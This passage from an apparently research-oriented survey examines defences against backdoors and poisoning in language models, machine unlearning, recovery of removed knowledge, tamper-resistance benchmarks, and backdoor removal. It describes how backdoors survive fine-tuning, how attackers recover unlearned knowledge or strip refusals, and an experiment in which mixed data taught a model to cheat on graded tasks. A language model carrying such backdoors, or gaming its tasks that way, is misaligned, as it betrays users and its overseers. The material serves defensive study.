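*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi et al., 2026) describes a method in which the defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to refuse harmful requests containing that trigger. If both backdoors use the same internal mechanism, removing the known one should disable the unknown one. On Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced the success rate of a hidden jailbreak backdoor from 84% to 1% when its trigger was a string of characters, and from 93% to 7% when its trigger was a Shakespearean style. With ordinary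 refusal training, the success rates were still 58% and 88%. The results were similar on Qwen and Mistral models of about the same size, and on Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion weights.

This works across very different triggers, but the defender has to guess the attacker's goal. When the dummy backdoor made the model insult the user and the unknown one was a jailbreak, the jailbreak still worked 48% to 84% of the time after the treatment. Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting several dummies with different goals, but someone attacking a language model can choose almost any goal.

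| Defence | Models, in weights | Families tested | New attacks | Attacker who knows the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahmoud and colleagues | six, 4 to 32 billion | three | new behaviours, with mixed results | not tested |
| Chen and colleagues | two, 7 to 8 billion | two | new tasks and attacks | one type, mostly stopped |
| Iwahana and colleagues | six, 1.5 to 32 billion | three | new triggers, but not new goals | not tested |
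| Wertheizer and colleagues | five, 7 to 14 billion | four | several types of jailbreak | five attacks, some of which work |

In every row, the developers rebuilt the defence for each model family. Readers can miss this when a paper's abstract mentions "generalisation". For example, *Critical-CoT* (Truong and Le, 2026) fine-tunes models to notice backdoors that corrupt their reasoning, and reports strong generalisation across domains and tasks. Here, generalisation means that a protected model stays protected in new uses, and an unprotected model would still need its own training.

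### What survives fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals because ordinary fine-tuning measures only how well the model reproduces the new answers. If the insurer's letters contain no dangerous requests, the measured error stays the same when the model stops refusing such requests, so nothing in the training protects that behaviour. To protect refusals, developers can mix examples of them into the fine-tuning data, as Iwahana and colleagues did. Fine-tuning can also make a model refuse harmless requests, so a company has to test for both problems.

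Backdoors often survive fine-tuning, probably because the company's data almost never contains the trigger, so training does little to change the weights that respond to it. By contrast, refusal depends on how the model begins an ordinary answer, which fine-tuning routinely changes.

Li and colleagues compared attacks and defences from before, during and after fine-tuning, and found that defences designed for one stage rarely worked against attacks from another. For example, a laboratory's safeguards against harmful fine-tuning might give no protection against a tampered adapter that a company installs afterwards. They also found that how well a defence worked depended on the model's design and on whether the model had already had safety training.

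Attacks also varied in how well they worked on different models. Editing weights to plant a backdoor worked on older models but had less effect on recent ones. In earlier studies of larger models, backdoors planted in one language carried over almost perfectly to other languages, but they failed to do so in models with 1 to 4 billion weights. A company that tests its defences on a small version of its model could therefore easily underestimate an attack.

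For image encoders, one can state exactly when robustness passes on, which is what Jia and colleagues hoped for in 2021. Suppose a laboratory proves that no permitted change to a picture moves the encoder's output E(x) by more than a distance r. A company leaves the encoder unchanged and adds a simple classifier that decides by the sign of

s(x) = w · E(x) + b

A permitted change can then alter s by at most ‖w‖ × r, so the decision is safe whenever |s(x)| > ‖w‖ × r. If r is 0.5 and ‖w‖ is 2, every picture with a score above 1 or below −1 is safe. But the company's training determines w, and if ‖w‖ is large, ‖w‖ × r can exceed |s(x)|. If the company fine-tunes the encoder too, the laboratory's value of r no longer applies and somebody has to prove a new one.

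Language models have no comparable limit on the input, and companies usually change the model's internal calculations when they fine-tune it. Some developers train models to resist tampering, but a company still has to check the version it deploys. A defence outside the model is easier to keep when the model changes. The output filter that blocks passwords and the part of CaMeL that controls where data may go are ordinary programs, so they enforce the same rules whichever model is used. The new model may complete fewer tasks under those rules, so the company would still have to test its usefulness.

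### Who needs transfer more?

A defence has to work nearly every time, because an attacker needs only one attack to transfer. About 1% of attacks from other models succeeded against the Mistral model protected by AnchorRep. If successes were independent, someone who tried one attack from each of 19 models on the same request would succeed about 17% of the time. The real figure is probably lower because successes are likely to cluster on the same few requests. A defence with a 95% chance of working on any given model has only a 36% chance of working on all of 20 unrelated models.

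A company usually needs a defence to work only on the model it uses, and it can test the defence on that model before release and reject it if it fails. An attacker often can't practise on a commercial product without sending queries that the company may notice. A defence that works on half of all models could still be valuable if each company can easily find out whether it works on its own.

Defenders are at a much greater disadvantage when they can't test a defence on the model they need to protect. Someone scanning a downloaded model has no labelled examples of its backdoors and must use a detection threshold set on other models, even though TrojAI's detectors could fail just because the backdoors were weaker. A laboratory that releases its weights has a similar problem, because it can't test every version that other people will fine-tune.

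### How to test transfer properly

When testing whether a defence transfers, the number of models matters more than the number of prompts. If a defence works on all of five randomly chosen models, it could still fail on as many as 45% of similar models, at 95% confidence. To show that it fails on fewer than 5%, researchers would have to test 59 models without a failure, which is probably more than the number of unrelated model families that exist. Researchers can't prove that a defence works on every model, but they could easily learn more than they do now.

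In a good experiment, developers would first tune their defence on a development set, such as Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion weights and two types of jailbreak. They would then publish all the defence's settings and thresholds. If the defence needs adjusting for each model, as AnchorRep does, they would also publish the adjustment procedure, including how much computing it may use.

An outside team would then test the defence on a larger Llama model, on a Gemma model of the original size, and on the original models with a new type of attack. Changing one thing at a time would show whether model size, model family or attack type causes a failure. A last set of tests would change all three, which is closest to what a company faces when it adopts a new model.

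The test would also have to meet the requirements of any good benchmark, including an attacker who adapts to the defence separately on each model. Estimating a success rate of about 5% to within two percentage points takes roughly 460 attacked requests. Four model families, three sizes and three types of attack make 36 combinations, or about 16,500 requests before counting the attacker's repeated tries. This is affordable for small models but expensive for the largest.

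To test a trained part of a defence, the team would move it to the new model unchanged, with its old threshold, and compare it with one built for that model from scratch. The difference would show how much performance is lost by moving it. To test whether fine-tuned models inherit a defence, the team would fine-tune a protected and an unprotected version of the same base model on the same harmless data, such as letters, code and medical notes. Attacking both versions before and after fine-tuning would show how much of the protected version's advantage remains. In all these tests, the team should report the worst model's result alongside the average, because a company that uses that model gets no benefit from better results on the others.

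## Can unwanted data or behaviour be removed for good?

A developer can remove a record for good by retraining without it, and preparing for this before the original training reduces the computation needed. Nobody can yet reliably remove a whole subject or a backdoor from a finished language model. Most methods only suppress the knowledge or behaviour, and a little further training often brings it back. Leaving the material out of the pre-training data has worked better, although a re-test in October 2026 cast doubt on how much better.

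### Exact unlearning

Suppose a policyholder asks the insurer to erase her letters, as European privacy law allows. The insurer can delete the files, but the software company has already fine-tuned its model on them. Unlearning means changing the model so that it no longer reflects those letters.

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, gave a strict definition. Training involves random choices, so a training program A can produce many different models from the same data. Let D be the data without the letters d. A method U unlearns exactly if

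distribution of U(A(D ∪ d), d) = distribution of A(D)

Nobody could then tell from the model whether the company had ever used the letters. Retraining from scratch on D meets this definition but takes a lot of computation. Differential privacy doesn't meet it, because it limits a record's influence without eliminating it.

To reduce the computation needed for retraining, Bourtoule and colleagues split the data into parts, called shards, and train one model on each. The models vote on every answer, as in the certificates against poisoning. Each letter is in only one shard, so the company has to retrain only one model to delete it. The training program also adds each shard's data in slices and saves a copy of the model before each slice, so retraining can start from the last copy saved before the letter was added.

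With 20 shards of 50 slices each, this method handled 8 deletions from a set of shopping records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and 18 deletions from a set of photographed house numbers 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, it handled 39 deletions only 1.36 times as fast, and accuracy (counting an answer as correct if it was among the model's top five) fell by 19 points. Starting from a pre-trained model greatly reduced that loss. The speed-up shrinks as deletions increase because scattered requests soon reach most of the shards. On average, 8 random deletions affect about 7 of the 20 shards, and 39 affect about 17.

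The guarantee also assumes that people don't base their deletion requests on the published model. If they do, their requests depend indirectly on how the company split the data. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) restores the guarantee by drawing each shard independently of the others.

The software company could use this method for its insurance letters by training a separate adapter on each shard, on top of a shared base model. A laboratory could hardly use it for pre-training, though, because each model would be trained on too little text to be useful.

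### Approximate and certified unlearning

Approximate unlearning adjusts the finished model until it behaves roughly as if it had never seen the data. Certified unlearning adds a proof of how close it gets, using the ε and δ of differential privacy. For every set O of possible models,

Pr[unlearned model ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model ∈ O] + δ

and the same holds with the two models swapped.

Most of these proofs assume that the training error is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, so that training always ends near the same lowest point. The training error of language models is not convex. In *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026), the working example that meets all the assumptions is regression with linear models. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) says its theorems should extend to some non-convex problems, but leaves open whether the assumptions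 hold for transformers, the design behind today's language models.

*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) avoids assumptions about convexity and how smoothly the error changes. According to the survey *SoK* (2026), newer methods of this kind fine-tune the model with added noise, which hides what remains of the deleted data.

An unlearning method can be certified and still guarantee almost nothing. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) attacked certified methods for neural networks to estimate how much they leak. For one method, it found essentially no leakage, although the certificate allowed an ε of 100,000, which is effectively no limit. Either the method works far better than anyone can prove, or the audit was too weak to find the leaks. For convex problems, the proven bounds and the audit's estimates were much closer. Evidence that unlearning works in language models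 therefore still comes almost entirely from tests.

### Why a subject is harder to remove than a record

The strict definition compares the model with one trained without certain records. This makes sense for the policyholder's letters, but a developer who wants a model to know nothing about making biological weapons has no list of records to leave out. Rando and colleagues point out that similar or identical content can appear in many places in a language model's training data, with no clear boundaries between data points.

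A model can therefore meet the definition and still have the unwanted knowledge. If the laboratory deletes one paper about a virus and retrains from scratch, it has unlearned that paper exactly, but the model may learn the same facts from a textbook or a news report, or work some of them out from ordinary biology. Deleting all biology from the training data would solve this but make the model useless to doctors.

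### Knowledge that comes back

Developers usually test removal by asking the model about the unwanted subject, then asking about other subjects to see whether it is still useful. A model can pass both tests while the unwanted knowledge remains in its weights.

Deeb and Roger designed a better test in 2024. The tester divides the unwanted facts into two groups with as little overlap as possible, tries to remove both, and then fine-tunes the model on 80% of the facts. If the model can answer questions about the other 20%, it must have kept those facts, because the fine-tuning data didn't contain them. After removal by methods that were then among the best, the model recovered at least 88% of the knowledge, according to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026).

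Xiao and colleagues ran this test on Llama 3.1 8B with multiple-choice questions about cyberattacks, where guessing scores about 25%. The original model scored 57.6%. After RMU, a common method that pushes the model's activations on unwanted text towards a random pattern, it scored 28.7%. Fine-tuning on the other facts raised the score to 54.6%, recovering about nine tenths of the loss. RMU had also reduced the model's score on a test of general knowledge from 65.1% to 52.8%, so the developer would have given up a lot of general knowledge for very little lasting protection.

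They explain the recovery by the directions in which a model's activations vary. A few directions account for most of the variation, and unlearning mainly changes the model along those. Further training quickly undoes such changes. After T steps, the share recovered in direction k is about

1 − e^(−cσ²T)

where σ² is the variation in that direction and c is a constant. By the time a direction has recovered by 95%, one with a hundredth of the variation has recovered by only 3%. Xiao and colleagues therefore designed a method, MCU, that acts on the directions with little variation.

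With the best combination that included MCU, the model scored 25.9% after removal and only 31.6% after further training. However, most of the improvement came from an earlier technique, CIR. With one basic removal method, the model recovered to 55.8%; adding CIR cut this to 37.2%, and adding MCU as well cut it to 31.6%. With only MCU added to RMU, the model still recovered to 53.9%.

*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) makes the strongest claim of lasting removal. A model treated with its method, JensUn, answered only 5% of held-out questions correctly after 200 steps of relearning on related facts, and 15% after 1,000. This is far better than RMU's result, but the two tests used different facts, and the JensUn model's accuracy was still rising.

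Some tests fine-tune the model on the forgotten material itself. The method in *BLADE* (2026) scored 0.97 out of 1 in one test on a measure combining forgetting with the quality of the model's other answers, but the paper reports that its results worsened after a single pass through the forgotten material. Such relearning is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge, because the same training would also teach a model that had never seen the material. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) makes the fairer comparison with a model retrained without the data. Its new method resisted relearning better than several common ones, but not as well as retraining.

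Knowledge can also return without anyone trying to recover it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) shows that fine-tuning an unlearned model on separate, harmless data tends to bring back the forgotten content. The software company could undo the laboratory's work just by training on insurance letters. An attacker can sometimes recover knowledge without any further training. *REBEL* (2026) did so with jailbreak prompts that a program improved over many rounds, and found that the usual tests can greatly underestimate how much an attacker can recover.

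### Leaving the material out

Knowledge that a model never learned can't remain hidden in it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied this idea in *Deep Ignorance* by training several language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. Before training, a program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. The stricter filter removed all the flagged documents, about 8% of the total. A milder filter passed some of them to a small classifier, which restored those it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the models did no worse on unrelated subjects.

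O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of text about the removed subject, over 10,000 steps. The models still showed much less knowledge of it than an unfiltered model. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text did not give the filtered models this knowledge either, but it quickly undid Circuit Breakers, a defence that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text.

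Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When the prompt included a scientific abstract containing the answer, the filtered models did well. Circuit Breakers prevented this, so the two defences complement each other. However, no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. O'Brien and colleagues also added false documents about biological threats to the training data, but this often made the filtered models better at answering the test questions.

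*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, October 2026) tested the same models again. It used the fact that a language model's attention to each word depends on multiplying two sets of numbers, called queries and keys. Multiplying all the query weights by α and dividing all the key weights by α leaves the products and the model's answers unchanged, but it changes how the model learns. With α at 8, each step of plain gradient descent changes the key weights 64 times as much as before, relative to their size, and the query weights a sixty-fourth as much.

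They fine-tuned each model for 293 steps on questions about dangerous biology. The table gives average accuracy over three runs.

| Model | Questions used in training | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rescaling let the filtered model catch up on the training questions and made the unfiltered model look as resistant as the filtered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may provide little or no resistance to tampering.

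The results don't fully support that conclusion. On new questions, which are a better test of knowledge, the rescaled filtered model was still six points behind the unfiltered one, though with three runs the gap could be chance. Some of the gain may also come from test-taking skill, since O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full set of biology questions. The re-test also gives little evidence about whether a filtered model could catch up in writing its own detailed answers. It does show that an attacker can change the number of steps a model withstands in seconds, so that number isn't a fixed property of what the model knows.

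Rosati and colleagues also prove that removing information can't guarantee that it will be slow to recover. They construct a model that gives the same output for every question, so the output contains no information about the right answers. The layers below the output still separate the questions well, and a single training step restores the answers.

### Suppressing a subject during pre-training

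In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression. They trained a model on data with the medical documents removed. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, making the model slightly worse at predicting medical text. They then measured how much medical text an attacker needed to make the model predict medical papers as well as one trained on unfiltered data.

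For models with about a billion weights, the attacker needed 0.10 million tokens after filtering whole documents, 0.15 million after filtering followed by RMU, and 0.23 million after filtering individual medical words. After suppression, the attacker needed 2.09 million. Suppression made the attacker need 3 times as much text as filtering alone for the smallest model, rising to 20 times for the largest. General performance hardly changed, but the models also got somewhat worse at biology.

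An attack therefore needs more text, but still very little, since even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text used to pre-train the model. On medical questions, the advantage over filtering individual words also disappeared by the end of a longer attack.

Differences in measurement and model size may explain why these figures seem to contradict O'Brien and colleagues, whose filtered models withstood 300 million tokens of further training. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer questions about dangerous biology. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well it predicted the text of medical papers, which a model can partly achieve by learning how such papers are written. Glarou and Jaggi also used much smaller models. The amount of further training a model withstands means little unless the developer also states what the attacker was trying to recover.

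### Training a model to resist tampering

Other developers let the model learn normally, then train it to keep its safeguards when someone changes the weights. One well-known method, TAR, simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during this training and adjusts the model so that the attack fails.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that developers of such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps. When other researchers attacked the defences, the best withstood only several hundred. Poorly chosen attack settings may explain part of the gap.

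To avoid this, Hossain and colleagues tried 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of model and attack, across 21 open-weight models and nine attacks. They kept the most harmful result in which the model's score on a knowledge test fell by no more than 10%. Every model scored above 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1 under at least one attack, including five hardened versions of Llama 3 8B, one of them trained with TAR. The hardened weights came from the defences' own developers, so the failures can't be due to errors in reproducing the methods.

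These tests measured whether a model still refuses harmful requests. Removing refusals is probably easier than restoring knowledge that a filter kept out, because the attacker doesn't have to teach the model anything.

| Method | Reported result | Harder or later test |
|---|---|---|
| Removal after training (RMU) | accuracy falls almost to guessing | about 90% of the loss recovered after training on related facts |
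| Removal after training (JensUn) | 15% of held-out answers back after 1,000 steps | none known |
| Tamper-resistant training | often thousands of steps or more | several hundred steps at best |
| Filtering before pre-training | 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens | level on training questions after 293 steps, once rescaled |
| Suppression during pre-training | 2.09 million tokens, 20 times as many as filtering | none known |

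### Removing a backdoor

A user who suspects a backdoor can try to remove it without knowing the trigger. The simplest way is to fine-tune the model on clean data, but backdoors often survive this. Pruning deletes neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs, since they may respond only to the trigger. Distillation uses a teacher model to retrain the suspect model on a small set of clean examples.

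SEAM, a more drastic method from a TrojAI team, first trains a classifier on clean data with random labels until it forgets both its task and the backdoor. It then retrains the classifier on a small set of correctly labelled clean data. The classifier relearns its task quickly, and the clean data contains nothing that would restore the backdoor.

TrojAI scored removal methods with a single number:

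fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × accuracy after / accuracy before

If a method cuts the attack success rate (ASR) from 90% to 9% and accuracy from 80% to 76%, its fidelity is 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. A method that stops the attack completely but cuts accuracy to 68% scores almost the same. For a bank worried about sabotage, the second result may be much better, so users need to see both parts of the score. Reese and colleagues also leave the user to decide what level of each is acceptable.

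*Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) dilutes the backdoor instead of looking for it. It merges the suspect model's weights with those of a clean model trained on less than a tenth of the training data. It also adds harmless explanations of the prompt's keywords to draw the model's attention away from a trigger. On five language models and eight attacks, this reduced attack success by up to 98%, with little effect on ordinary accuracy. The paper also reports that the defence withstood attackers who knew about it.

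Lethe is designed for a customer who gives a company a pre-trained model to fine-tune and gets back a backdoored version. The customer still has the original model and can easily train a clean version from it. Someone who downloads a model with a backdoor from pre-training has no clean original, and merging two models that share the backdoor may not weaken it.

DeCNIP, the method in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, searches for words that make a model treat harmful requests like harmless ones, then prunes the neurons that respond to those words. It changed only 0.1% of the neurons in six language models, cut attack success by more than 95%, and kept 97% of ordinary performance on average. The search suits backdoors that unlock forbidden answers, but it would probably need a different target for a backdoor that inserts insecure code.

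A backdoor can remain after a 95% cut in its success rate. If a trigger worked on 70% of requests before, it would still work on 3.5% afterwards, which is enough for an attacker who can keep trying. Testers also usually measure success with the trigger they planted. Other words can set off the same backdoor, so a method might weaken the response to that trigger but not to the others. Someone cleaning a stranger's model can't measure the drop, because they don't know the trigger.

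### When clean data creates a backdoor

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data to a poisoned training set can create a backdoor even when the poisoned data alone does not.

Researchers told a language model to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 resulting examples contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these examples alone, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the instruction. Another copy, fine-tuned on the combined data, answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned someone else.

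Longer training doesn't explain this. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps produced no German, and using 20 times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4%.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the model can't tell at first whether the German influence belongs to the name or to the task of continuing lists, because the two always occur together. It mostly attributes the influence to the task, so nothing shows in ordinary conversation. The clean lists show that the task occurs without the influence, which leaves the name. In their simplified model, the share of the behaviour that carries over to a conversation mentioning Michael is

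L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar their tasks are, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is to change the model's response to the task and to the name, respectively. With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with q = 1, L rises from 3% without clean data to 76% with 100,000 clean examples. If the clean data is unrelated, q is 0 and L stays at 3%.

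The effect also occurred with a more worrying behaviour. The poisoned examples showed a model cheating on small tasks, under an instruction that said only the grade mattered. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that instruction, up from 4.3% before training. When four fifths of the training examples were clean answers to similar tasks, the rate was 15.7%. Under a normal instruction, the rate hardly changed.

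These experiments used small models, mostly with adapters and always with data the researchers had constructed, and nobody has tested the effect in pre-training. They also mixed the clean and poisoned data, so they don't show that fine-tuning a backdoored model on clean data afterwards makes the backdoor stronger. But they expose a weakness in checking datasets one at a time. The software company could train a test model on a purchased dataset, find nothing wrong, and still create a backdoor by mixing the dataset with its own clean letters. It would have to test the model trained on the final mixture, including with prompts that resemble each source. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that identify a source, such as names or templates, before mixing, but they haven't tested whether this works.
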